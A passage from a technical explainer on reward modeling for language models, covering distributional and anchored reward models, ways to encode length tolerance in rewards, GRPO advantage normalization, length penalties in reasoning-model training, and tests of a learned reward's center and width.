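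*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats the variance as a measure of the model's confidence, but also suggests that several peaks can represent disagreement among annotators. The calibration test supports only the first interpretation. The two call for different responses, because more labels would reduce the model's uncertainty but wouldn't resolve disagreement among people who want different things.

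### Free-form distributions

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid choosing a shape for the distribution in advance. They borrow a method from image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Their reward model turns random noise into a score, in four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and reply and summarizes them as a list of numbers.
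2. A small network starts from a random score.
3. The network estimates how much of that score is noise and removes some of it, ten times over.
4. The whole process runs 32 times, and the 32 results form the predicted distribution.

In training, the researchers mix noise ε into a real rating r₀ to get r = √a · r₀ + √(1 − a) · ε, where a sets the amount of noise. The network takes r and the summary of the reply as input and estimates the noise as ε̂. The loss is the squared error (ε̂ − ε)². If half the ratings for similar replies are 1 and half are 4, an ordinary regression would predict 2.5, while the diffusion model can learn to finish near 1 in half its runs and near 4 in the other half.

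One version was trained on 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. It averaged 66.2% on standard benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for a model that the researchers describe as trained on the same data with single scores. Its language model came from another reward model, which scored 64.3%, so the gain over that starting point was about two points.

A second version learned from 273,000 pairs without ratings and averaged 65.8%. The diffusion loss needs a rating to add noise to, so the researchers invented one for each reply. These ratings were symmetrical around zero, with the chosen reply always 1 point ahead. The researchers also added a Bradley–Terry loss to reinforce the order. The scale of the spread therefore comes from their choice of 1 point, not from how much anyone preferred a reply.

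#### Comparison with human ratings

The researchers compared the first version's distributions with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For 24% of replies, annotators had given both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Turning the model's distribution for a reply into the human one would require moving the scores by 0.80 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average distance was 1.03 when they instead used the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every reply. For correctness, the model did better than the overall distribution by this measure but slightly worse by the two others they tried.

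The model's distributions were also more likely to have multiple peaks when people disagreed. They had more than one peak for 63.2% of replies that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, compared with 37.6% of replies whose ratings differed by at most 1 point. The shape therefore carries some information about disagreement, but people may well agree about a reply whose distribution has multiple peaks.

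The same spread also reflects the model's uncertainty. When the researchers discarded the 30% of cases where the best two replies were hardest to tell apart, the model's accuracy in picking correct answers to math problems rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. Differences in taste are unlikely to explain this, because a math answer is right or wrong. The training data had only one rating per attribute for each reply, so the model had to learn the spread from how ratings varied across replies it treated as similar. Those ratings can differ because people disagree or because the model misses a difference between the replies.

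### Fixing the mean and the spread with two thresholds

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, by Fang, Han and colleagues, addresses a problem with learning a mean and a variance from choices. In a Gaussian reward model, the probability of choosing one reply over another is Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)), where r is the mean and s the standard deviation. This probability stays the same if we add a constant to both means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

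For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5 give a choice rate of 92%, and so do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1. The spread is twice as wide in the second case, but no amount of choice data is enough to distinguish them. The multiplier can also differ between prompts, as the noise level can in Khorasani and colleagues' model, so a wider spread at one prompt than at another may reflect only a larger multiplier.

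#### The solution

Fang and colleagues add two acceptability labels, or *anchors*, for each reply. The first records whether its score reaches a low threshold τ₁, and the second whether it reaches a higher threshold τ₂. The chance of reaching each threshold is

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s)

Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r, which gives

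s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1:

| Reply | Reaches −1 | Reaches 1 | z₁ | z₂ | Spread s | Mean r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2/2 = 1 | −1 + 1 × 2 = 1 |
| B | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2/1 = 2 | −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0 |

Reply A has the higher mean and the narrower spread. The model also predicts that people would choose A over B 67% of the time, which provides a check on the labels.

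One threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the spread. Reply B's 69% at the lower threshold fits a mean of 0 with a spread of 2, but also a mean of −0.5 with a spread of 1. Comparisons between replies don't resolve this, because multiplying every spread and every mean's distance from the threshold by the same factor leaves all predictions unchanged. A second threshold does, because the distance between the two thresholds fixes the unit of the scale.

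The thresholds should be neither too close together nor too extreme. With 100 independent labels for reply B, thresholds of −1 and 1 would estimate its spread with an error of about 14%. Thresholds of −0.1 and 0.1 would raise the error to about 50%, since nearly every draw that reaches one also reaches the other. If both thresholds are very high or very low, almost all the labels are the same and carry little information.

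The model learns from many replies at once. Its loss is the ordinary loss for choices plus 0.1 times a loss for predicting whether each reply falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. For choices, Fang and colleagues use the share of annotators who preferred each reply, but they drop pairs on which annotators split evenly, which include some of the most contested pairs. Fang and colleagues also prove that the errors in the mean and the spread shrink as the data grow, at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets.

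#### Results

The reward models were trained on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models take the place of human annotators. The labels came from either a reward model called Skywork or one of two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4. The table gives some of the accuracies on RewardBench, by training data and base model size.

| Data and base model | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
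|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B parameters | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |

The gains were large on MultiPref and almost absent for the largest model on HelpSteer2. They were also small on PPE-Preference, which tests how well a model predicts human choices. The largest model trained on MultiPref scored 60.4% on that test with Bradley–Terry and 61.3% with Skywork anchors.

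Without anchors, the predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated, and adding anchors weakened the correlation. When the researchers trained a small chatbot on each reward and had another reward model judge the replies, the anchored versions stayed stable, while the plain Gaussian reward soon led to worse replies.

#### What the anchor labels identify

Part of the improvement may come from learning from a better judge. Skywork by itself scored 93.1% on RewardBench, well above every model in the table, so a weaker model could learn from its labels which replies are good. This objection applies less to the DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels, because three of the five models in the table that used them outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself, which scored 81.7%. A fairer comparison would train a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels.

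The proof assumes that each label comes from a fresh draw of the same varying score that drives people's choices. Fang and colleagues meet this condition in a simulation, and the anchored model recovers both the mean and the spread. But in the experiments with real replies, they gave each reply one score from another model and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. A fixed score is either above or below each threshold, so the true rate at which any one reply exceeds a threshold is 0% or 100%, which implies no spread.

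A trained model will still produce rates between those extremes because it can't perfectly predict the other model's score, so that part of the spread reflects uncertainty about that score. The choices add some information about human disagreement, but the scale comes from the labels, which contain none. The lower threshold isn't a standard of acceptability either, since it is set so that a quarter of the replies fall below it, however good they are.

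Asking several people whether each reply is acceptable, and whether it is good, would better match the theorem's assumptions. The mean and spread would describe approval across those people, if they applied similar standards. The spread would still mix disagreement between people with noise in each person's answers, unless each person answered more than once.

The mean would determine the tolerated range. For one reviewer judging replies of many lengths, the Gaussian model puts acceptance at 50% wherever the mean equals the lower threshold, whatever the spread. If that threshold is −1, the tolerant reviewer's mean approval of −0.0001(b − 200)² reaches it at 100 and 300 words. The spread affects only how sharply acceptance falls around those lengths. At 320 words, the reviewer would accept 19% of replies with a spread of 0.5 and 41% with a spread of 2.

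## Turning location and tolerance into a training reward

Once developers have estimated a reviewer's preferred point and tolerated range, they have to build both into a reward. If training always reached the highest-scoring behavior, only the preferred point would affect the result. The tolerant and strict reviewers' curves both peak at 200 words, so a model trained on either curve would write 200 words.

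### Why the peak is not enough

The drift penalty stops training short of the reward's peak. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses the ideal solution from the first section, with λ instead of τ as the weight on the drift penalty. This solution weights each reply by its original probability times exp(r/λ). If the reward depends only on length, the same rule applies to the distribution of lengths.

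Suppose the starting model's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean b₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the reward is −k(b − m)². After training, the probability of length b is proportional to

exp(−(b − b₀)² / 2s₀²) · exp(−k(b − m)² / λ)

Both factors are bell curves, so their product is one too. Collecting the terms in b gives

mean = b₀ + a(m − b₀), standard deviation = s₀√(1 − a), where a = 2ks₀² / (λ + 2ks₀²)

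Here a is the fraction of the distance from b₀ to m that training moves the average. With b₀ = 400, s₀ = 100, m = 200, λ = 1 and k = 1/5000, a is 4/5, and the trained model averages 240 words with a standard deviation of 45. If k is four times smaller, a is 1/2, and the model averages 300 words with a standard deviation of 71. An error of that size in k, which sets strictness, therefore shifts the average by 60 words even if m is correct.

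| Strictness k | Average length after training | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 300 words | 71 words |
| 0.0001 (tolerant reviewer) | 267 words | 58 words |
| 0.0002 | 240 words | 45 words |
| 0.0025 (strict reviewer) | 204 words | 14 words |

This error is easy to make because only the product βk can be learned from comparisons. A reward learned from the choices of either the tolerant reviewer (β = 2) or the strict one (β = 0.08) would lead to an average of 240 words, while their true curves would lead to 267 for the tolerant reviewer and 204 for the strict one. If annotators became careless and β fell to a quarter of its value, the average would rise from 240 to 300, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

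Developers can correct a reward that is too flat by lowering λ. Cutting λ to a quarter brings the average back to 240 words, but it also magnifies every other error in the reward. If the reward model overrates a reply by 2 points, then before the probabilities are rescaled to add to 1, training makes that reply e² ≈ 7 times too likely when λ = 1 and e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times too likely when λ = ¼. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/λ. A single λ also cannot correct strictness that is too low for some prompts and too high for others.

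The objection holds in two cases. First, k doesn't affect the ideal result if the drift penalty is negligible, the model can hit its target precisely, and nothing else competes with length. Second, k doesn't matter if developers leave the model unchanged, sample several replies, and keep the one with the highest score, because that choice depends only on the order of the scores. In both cases, k matters again once there is a second objective. If each extra word adds c points of some other reward, the best length on the quadratic curve is m + c/(2k). With c = 0.005, that is 225 words for the tolerant reviewer and 201 for the strict one, even with no drift penalty.

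### Four ways to encode tolerance

The quadratic is only one way to write tolerance into a reward. In the table, q is the reward for everything except length, and A is the approval curve. The gradient is how much the length part of the reward changes with each extra word above the preferred length.

| Encoding | Formula | Gradient inside the range | Gradient outside | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
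| Quadratic target | q − k(b − m)² | −2k(b − m) | −2k(b − m) | Penalizes differences nobody minds |
| Flat band | q − s · max(0, \|b − m\| − w) | 0 | −s | Behavior settles at the edge |
| Threshold constraint | Maximize average q while average A ≥ T | 0 if the average has room to spare | Just steep enough to meet the threshold | Some replies fall far short while others compensate |
| Hard limit | q if \|b − m\| ≤ w, otherwise a fixed penalty | 0 | 0, after a sudden drop at the edge | No guidance for a model that starts far outside |

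The flat band describes a tolerant person most directly, but a model trained on it will not spread its replies evenly over the range. With the tolerant reviewer's band of 100 to 300 words and slope of 0.01, any length bonus below 0.01 per word moves the best length to 300. With a bonus above 0.01, there is no best length, because each extra word adds more reward than the penalty takes away. The drift penalty also pushes replies toward the edge. If the starting model averages 400 words as before and λ = 1, the most common length after training is exactly 300 words, and about two-thirds of replies are still longer than that. A developer who wants most replies inside the range has to make the penalty outside it steeper or train on a narrower band than the one people accept.

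Researchers have also added a slight slope inside the band. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) compares four rewards for writing "about" a given number of words, defined as within 10%. One only checks whether the length is in range. Another has a flat top, which the paper warns may not encourage the model to get closer to the target. The other two also reward closeness inside the range, using a linear or exponential penalty. This helps with accuracy, but it reintroduces a preference that an indifferent reader doesn't have. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types* (2024) uses a flat top. When the instruction asks for 75 to 125 words, replies in that range have zero error and don't change the model's parameters.

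*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses separate settings for the location, width and slopes of a length penalty. It trains a model to imitate real users and bases the penalty on the ratio of the model's reply length to the real user's. The penalty is zero within a chosen range of ratios and grows linearly outside it, faster for short replies than for long ones, up to a cap of 0.25 or 0.40 depending on the type of conversation. The cap keeps length from outweighing the rest of the reward, but replies that reach it can deviate further in length without any added penalty. The researchers based the settings on replies from their starting model, so the range doesn't measure what any reader would tolerate.

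A threshold constraint avoids having to guess the slope. With a threshold of −1 on the tolerant reviewer's quadratic curve, the best length is 300 words whether the bonus for length is 0.005 or 0.012 per word, because the penalty adjusts to match. But a constraint on average approval lets some replies fall below the threshold. If half the replies have 200 words and half have 341, average approval is −1, even though the reviewer would reject every 341-word reply.

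Hard limits are simple to check, but they can leave a model with nothing to learn from. Many developers train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the limit is 300 words and the starting model averages 600, with a standard deviation of 100. Only about 2% of groups of 16 replies would contain one short enough to pass. In the other groups, a reply of 310 words would get the same score under this limit as one of 700.

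### Length rewards for reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, already use all these shapes except the quadratic and the constraint. They measure length in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Their targets usually come from computing budgets rather than an approval curve, but the formulas have the same problems.

#### A soft upper edge

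Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, describe a training system for mathematical reasoning that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For a reply of L tokens they add the penalty

0 if L ≤ 16,384; (16,384 − L)/4,096 up to 20,480 tokens; −1 beyond that

This is the upper half of a flat band, with a floor. It has no preferred length. Past the band's edge at 16,384 tokens, the score falls by one point per 4,096 tokens until it reaches the floor. A correct answer scores 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at 20,480, which is still better than a short wrong answer scores.

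Their results suggest that a harsh limit does more damage than a gradual one. At first, replies that were cut off at the length limit received a penalty even if the reasoning was sound. Ignoring those replies in training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. Another change to the algorithm raised it to 38%, and the soft penalty raised it to 41%. The researchers added these changes one after another, so the soft penalty's three-point gain might have been different in another order.

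Other developers have reused the formula, including Mistral in *Magistral* (2025). *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) measures usage as a share of each task's budget, so that the same penalty works for any budget. Its rewards for success run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to +1, so it halves the length penalty, which would otherwise count twice as much relative to success.

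Results elsewhere have been less favorable. In *VL Norm* (2025), a soft penalty over 2,048 tokens produced the shortest replies of the methods compared and limited performance. *DARTS* (2026) reports that a larger-than-usual length penalty lowered performance on other tasks by 2–7%. Penalizing length too strictly makes the model cut reasoning it needs.

#### An exact length and a maximum

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the target in the prompt, for example "Think for 1,024 tokens." Their first reward, for a model called L1-Exact, is

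1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus α · |target − L|

The prompt sets the location, the tolerated range has no width, and α = 0.0003 sets the slope on both sides. At this rate, a correct answer is worth 3,333 tokens of error. The second reward, for L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

α · (target − L) + 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

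This formula adds a preference for brevity to the limit, so lengths just below the target don't all score the same. A correct answer exactly on target scores only 0.5, and shorter correct answers score more. If α is again 0.0003, the score keeps rising until the answer is 1,667 tokens below the target.

On mathematics problems, the average length of L1-Exact's replies was within about 3% of the target, but replies that were too long and too short cancelled out in that average. The typical error of an individual reply, measured as a root mean square, was 18%. Further training cut this to 10% and left the error of the average at 3%, so the model had learned the location before it learned to stay close to it. On general reasoning and general knowledge questions, which were not part of the training, the average missed the target by 21% and 41%, respectively.

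L1-Exact was about one percentage point less accurate than a similar model trained without a length target. L1-Max matched that model's accuracy, often with as few as half the tokens L1-Exact used, because it could answer easy problems briefly. Later developers adapted the rewards to larger models. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses the exact reward with a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 steps of training with the exact reward, followed by about 100 with the maximum-length reward.

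#### Cutoffs and steps

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well a simple length cutoff works. They trained a small model with a limit shorter than its usual replies and counted unfinished replies as wrong.

| Cutoff in training | Average length on four tests | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
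| None (original model) | 10,177 tokens | 56.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 2,915 tokens | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,646 tokens | 49.4% | 19.2% |

The longer cutoff saved 71% of the tokens and did little harm on average, but it did more harm on AIME, the hardest test. Over 75% of replies to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on an easier test. A single limit for all prompts was too strict for those that needed longer replies.

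The alternative, LASER, leaves plenty of room for long answers and gives correct answers a bonus of 0.5 if they are within a target length. A long correct answer loses the bonus but still earns the full point for correctness. Another version, LASER-D, sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them during training. LASER-D and a close variant raised AIME accuracy by 6.1 points over the original model while using 63% fewer tokens. A single reward therefore doesn't always have to trade accuracy against brevity, provided that the target length varies with the prompt.

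### Good enough instead of best

The idea of a threshold beyond which improvement hardly matters comes from Herbert Simon's work on how people and organizations make decisions. Simon argued in 1955 that people lack the knowledge, time and mental capacity to find the best option, so they *satisfice*, meaning they set an aspiration level and accept an option that reaches it. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, quote Simon's remark that a chess player "needs only to look for a 'good' move".

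Li, Wang and Zhou formalize this by comparing a person's utility with a step that is 0 below the aspiration level and 1 above it. If the utility is always within ε of such a step and ε is less than ½, there can be only one aspiration level, because between two different levels the utility would have to be within ε of both 0 and 1, which is impossible. But a smooth curve must pass through ½ on its way up, so the result covers only people whose acceptance jumps at that level and excludes the gradual curves of the unfolding models.

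*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models with a method called SITAlign. It maximizes one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold T:

maximize E[helpfulness] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[harmlessness] ≥ T

SITAlign does this while the model is writing, without retraining it. At each step it takes ten candidates for the next token and estimates how helpful and harmless the finished reply would be with each one. It then multiplies each candidate's original probability by

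exp((helpfulness + μ · harmlessness)/λ)

and picks the next token accordingly. The weight μ is zero if the threshold isn't at risk and rises when it is. The developer supplies the edge of the acceptable range, and the method works out how steep the penalty has to be. It calculates μ by an approximation, however, so it doesn't guarantee that every reply meets the threshold.

To justify using a threshold, the researchers generated 20 replies to each prompt from a safety dataset and scored them with a reward model for harmlessness. They divided the scores, which ran from −36 to 0, into six equal bands and used GPT-4 to classify replies as harmless or not. GPT-4 classified over 90% of those scoring above −12 as harmless. This supports a cutoff for a yes-or-no judgment, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to how far above −12 a reply scores, because GPT-4 didn't rate whether one harmless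 reply was safer than another. A score of −12 may also mean different things on different prompts if the reward model was trained on comparisons between replies to the same prompt, since adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how its replies compare.

The main experiment compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives. GPT-4 rated each method's replies against a baseline model's, and each method's score was its rate of wins and ties. With the harmlessness threshold set to give a 50% rate of wins and ties, SITAlign scored 22.3% higher than the other method on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. SITAlign also ends up maximizing a weighted sum, so some of its advantage may come from giving harmlessness less weight. A fairer test would match the two methods on harmlessness first. Raising SITAlign's threshold improved harmlessness at the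 expense of helpfulness, until harmlessness leveled off.

All these results rely on GPT-4, which both helped to justify the threshold and judged the outcome. If GPT-4 judges harmlessness differently from people, the threshold will be wrong and the evaluation will not reveal it.

### How normalization erases strictness

Even a reward with the right location, width and slope can lose the slope in training. GRPO usually converts each reward R in a group into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training favors that reply:

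advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Multiplying all the rewards by 25 multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by 25, so nothing changes. Suppose a group contains replies of 200, 300 and 400 words and the reward depends only on length:

| Reward | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, tolerant | 0, −1, −4 | 0.98, 0.39, −1.37 |
| Quadratic, strict | 0, −25, −100 | 0.98, 0.39, −1.37 |
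| Flat band, tolerant | 0, 0, −1 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
| Flat band, strict | 0, −0.8, −1.8 | 1.18, 0.09, −1.27 |

The two quadratic rewards now have identical effects, so training with the strict reviewer's reward would produce the same model as training with the tolerant reviewer's, even with a drift penalty. The flat bands still differ because their widths change the relative spacing of the scores. Doubling the slope s of either band would have no effect on training.

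Adding a reward for correctness brings some of the strictness back, but unevenly, because the effect of a given miss on a reply's advantage then depends on whether the other replies in the group are correct. Suppose four replies miss L1-Exact's target by 0, 10, 20 and 30 tokens. If all four are correct, their rewards differ by at most 0.009, yet their advantages run from 1.34 to −1.34, the same as if they had missed by 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. If the last reply is wrong, most of the standard deviation comes from correctness, and the gap in advantage between the first two replies is about 130 times smaller.

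*TreeRPO* (2025) points out that normalization gives rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 the same advantages as rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. It proposes dividing by μ(1 − μ) instead of the standard deviation, where μ is the group's mean reward, which would make the advantages ±2 in the first case and ±0.04 in the second. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that in groups where every attempt at a task fails, normalization can cancel the small coefficient on a secondary reward and scale that reward up to full size. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that normalization cancels a deliberate adjustment to the scale of right-or-wrong rewards for each prompt. The adjustment survives if training subtracts the mean but doesn't divide.

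#### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation because it biases training toward some questions. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is smallest for questions the model almost always or almost never gets right, so dividing by it gives those questions more weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%.

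Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. Liu, Chen and colleagues also removed a second division, by the length of each reply, which had reduced the penalty per token for long wrong answers. That change probably explains most of the shortening. Their experiment also used only rewards of 0 and 1, so it didn't test what happens to degrees of approval.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested graded rewards, which are closer to an approval curve. They combined scores for specific requirements and overall quality with automatic checks of things like length. They argued that a group of replies scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 differs much more in quality than one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but that dividing by the spread of each group's scores makes the two look alike. When they replaced the division with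 a fixed multiplier of 6, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak. This was a single diagnostic comparison, and the replies were scored by a different model than in their main experiments.

Other tests have had mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), dropping the division added an average of 0.06 to a measure of how faithfully a model expresses uncertainty. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), Dr. GRPO improved accuracy on school mathematics by only 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two short runs, about as much as repeated runs differ by chance.

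*GDPO* (2026) found a serious drawback to omitting the division when a small model was trained to use software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. With ordinary GRPO, the model used the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, that rate was 0% over five runs, although the reward for correct calls rose higher than with ordinary GRPO. Normalizing each reward separately before combining them raised the format rate to 81%.

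Separate normalization gives every objective a comparable influence, but it removes relative strictness, such as the rate at which L1-Exact trades tokens for correct answers. A developer who uses it has to restore that rate with an explicit weight after the division. Skipping the division preserves the rate, but the developer then has to choose the reward's overall scale together with λ and check that no objective is too weak to learn.

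## Checking the center and width of a learned reward

Developers can find errors in a reward model before training on it. They can use the model to score a series of replies that differ in one way, then compare the scores with people's opinions of the same replies.

### A sweep along one dimension

The test has six steps:

1. Choose a behavior dimension and a set of prompts for which people want roughly the same thing.
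2. For each prompt, write about seven versions of one reply, spread along the dimension until people object at both ends.
3. Add a version at the preferred point that has a different kind of flaw, such as a factual error. This is the yardstick.
4. Score every version with the reward model. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, so subtract the score of the same version (say, the 200-word one) before averaging over prompts.
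5. Ask people to rate their approval of each version and, separately, whether they would accept it.
6. Compare the peaks, the slopes and the edges of the two curves.

Reward and approval have different units, so without the yardstick, a reward that is too lenient about length looks the same as a correct reward on a smaller scale.

Here are invented results for reviewers who all have the same approval curve:

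| Version | Mean approval (−4 to +4) | Acceptance | Reward, relative to 200 words | Reward in approval points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | −3.0 | 5% | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 100 words | −1.0 | 27% | −0.50 | 2.0 |
| 150 words | 1.4 | 80% | −0.20 | 2.6 |
| 200 words | 3.0 | 95% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 250 words | 1.8 | 86% | −0.15 | 2.7 |
| 300 words | −0.2 | 45% | −0.40 | 2.2 |
| 350 words | −2.2 | 10% | −0.65 | 1.7 |
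| 200 words, one factual error | 0 | 50% | −1.50 | 0 |

The factual error lowers approval by 3 points and reward by 1.5, so one point of reward corresponds to two points of approval. Doubling the rewards and adding 3 gives the last column.

Both curves peak at 200 words, so the learned reward has the right center, but it is too wide. People's approval crosses zero at about 121 and 295 words, while the converted reward is well above zero at every length. Going from 200 words to 300 lowers approval by 3.2 points but converted reward by only 0.8, so the reward model penalizes the extra length a quarter as much as people do. In the earlier example with a drift penalty, an error of that size moved the trained model's average length from 240 words to 300.

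The acceptability labels confirm this. Half the reviewers accept the version with the error, so its reward of −1.5 marks the threshold of acceptability. The 50-word version scores −0.75, which is above that threshold, but only 5% of reviewers accept it.

If single ratings typically vary by 1.5 points around their mean, 25 ratings of each version give a standard error of 0.3, which is small enough to detect a fourfold error. The reading takes under three hours at 250 words a minute.

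### Why held-out accuracy misses the error

The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the reply people chose in pairs kept out of training. The reward in the table ranks all 21 pairs of lengths correctly, so its accuracy on those pairs would be as high as possible.

Test pairs that trade length against something else hardly help to check the reward's center and width. Suppose exactly one reply in every pair has a factual error. Each reply has a 40% chance of being 200 words long, a 25% chance each of being 150 or 250, and a 5% chance each of being 100 or 300. Reviewers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one point of approval equal to one unit of log-odds. A perfect copy of their approval curve would predict 91.3% of their choices, and the reward in the table would predict 90.1%.

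The difference comes from the 4% of pairs in which a correct reply of 100 or 300 words is paired with a flawed one of 200 words. Reviewers slightly prefer the flawed reply, but the reward model scores the correct one higher. With 1,000 test pairs the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a gap this small would be easy to miss. A reward model that ignored length would also score 90.1%, because it too would always score the reply without the error higher.

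Real benchmarks can be just as insensitive. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it before the model calculated its score. In an older reward model, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five reward models they tested, the correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction for expressions of uncertainty left the average at 70.1%, although it made the reward models favor noticeably more hedged replies.

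Comparing choice rates is more informative than counting correct predictions. The reviewers in the table would choose 200 words over 300 in 96% of cases, while the reward scores predict 60%. But this comparison needs repeated choices and still can't separate strictness from consistency.

Utilities fitted to a language model's own preferences can also predict held-out choices well without predicting how hard the model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between outcomes, such as different policies or saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility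 outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Directly urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort.

The connection to reward models is only an analogy, because these utilities describe what the models choose, not what people approve of. The study doesn't test whether the sizes of the fitted utilities were right, but it shows that a fit can predict more choices of the same kind very well and still fail to predict a different kind of behavior.

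### The Pearson distance correlation

Kaufmann and colleagues, who developed ResponseRank, also proposed a measure of whether a reward model has learned preference strengths. For each pair of replies, let D be the true difference in utility and E the difference in reward, both without their signs. The *Pearson distance correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the two:

PDC = Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)(Eᵢ − Ē) / √[Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)² · Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)²]

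It is 1 if the reward differences are proportional to the true ones and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a person's approval of replies A, B, C and D is 3, 2, 1 and −3, while the reward model scores them 3, −1, −2 and −3. The person likes A, B and C and dislikes D, but the reward model scores A far above the other three.

| Pair | True difference | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 4 |
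| A and C | 2 | 5 |
| A and D | 6 | 6 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 5 | 2 |
| C and D | 4 | 1 |

Both columns have a mean of 3.17. The numerator is 4.83 and each sum of squares in the denominator is 22.83, so the PDC is 4.83/22.83 = 0.21. The reward model ranks all six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%.

In one of Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit had a PDC of 0.53 and predicted 76.9% of choices, compared with 0.68 and 80.8% for ResponseRank. Bradley–Terry therefore learns something about preference strength from choices alone. Kaufmann and colleagues prefer the PDC to calibration error because calibration error also changes when the ranking is wrong or the utilities are rescaled.

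But ignoring scale can hide the kind of error found in the sweep. Across the seven lengths, the reward differences are proportional to the approval differences, so the PDC is 1 even though the reward is four times too lenient. Adding the version with the factual error lowers the PDC to 0.15, because the reward model gives that error far too much weight relative to length. The measure can therefore detect relative strictness, but only if the replies differ in more than one way.

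The PDC, like preference strengths, leaves out the zero level. It also ignores signs, so a reward model that ranks every reply backwards can score 1. Developers therefore need to report accuracy alongside it.

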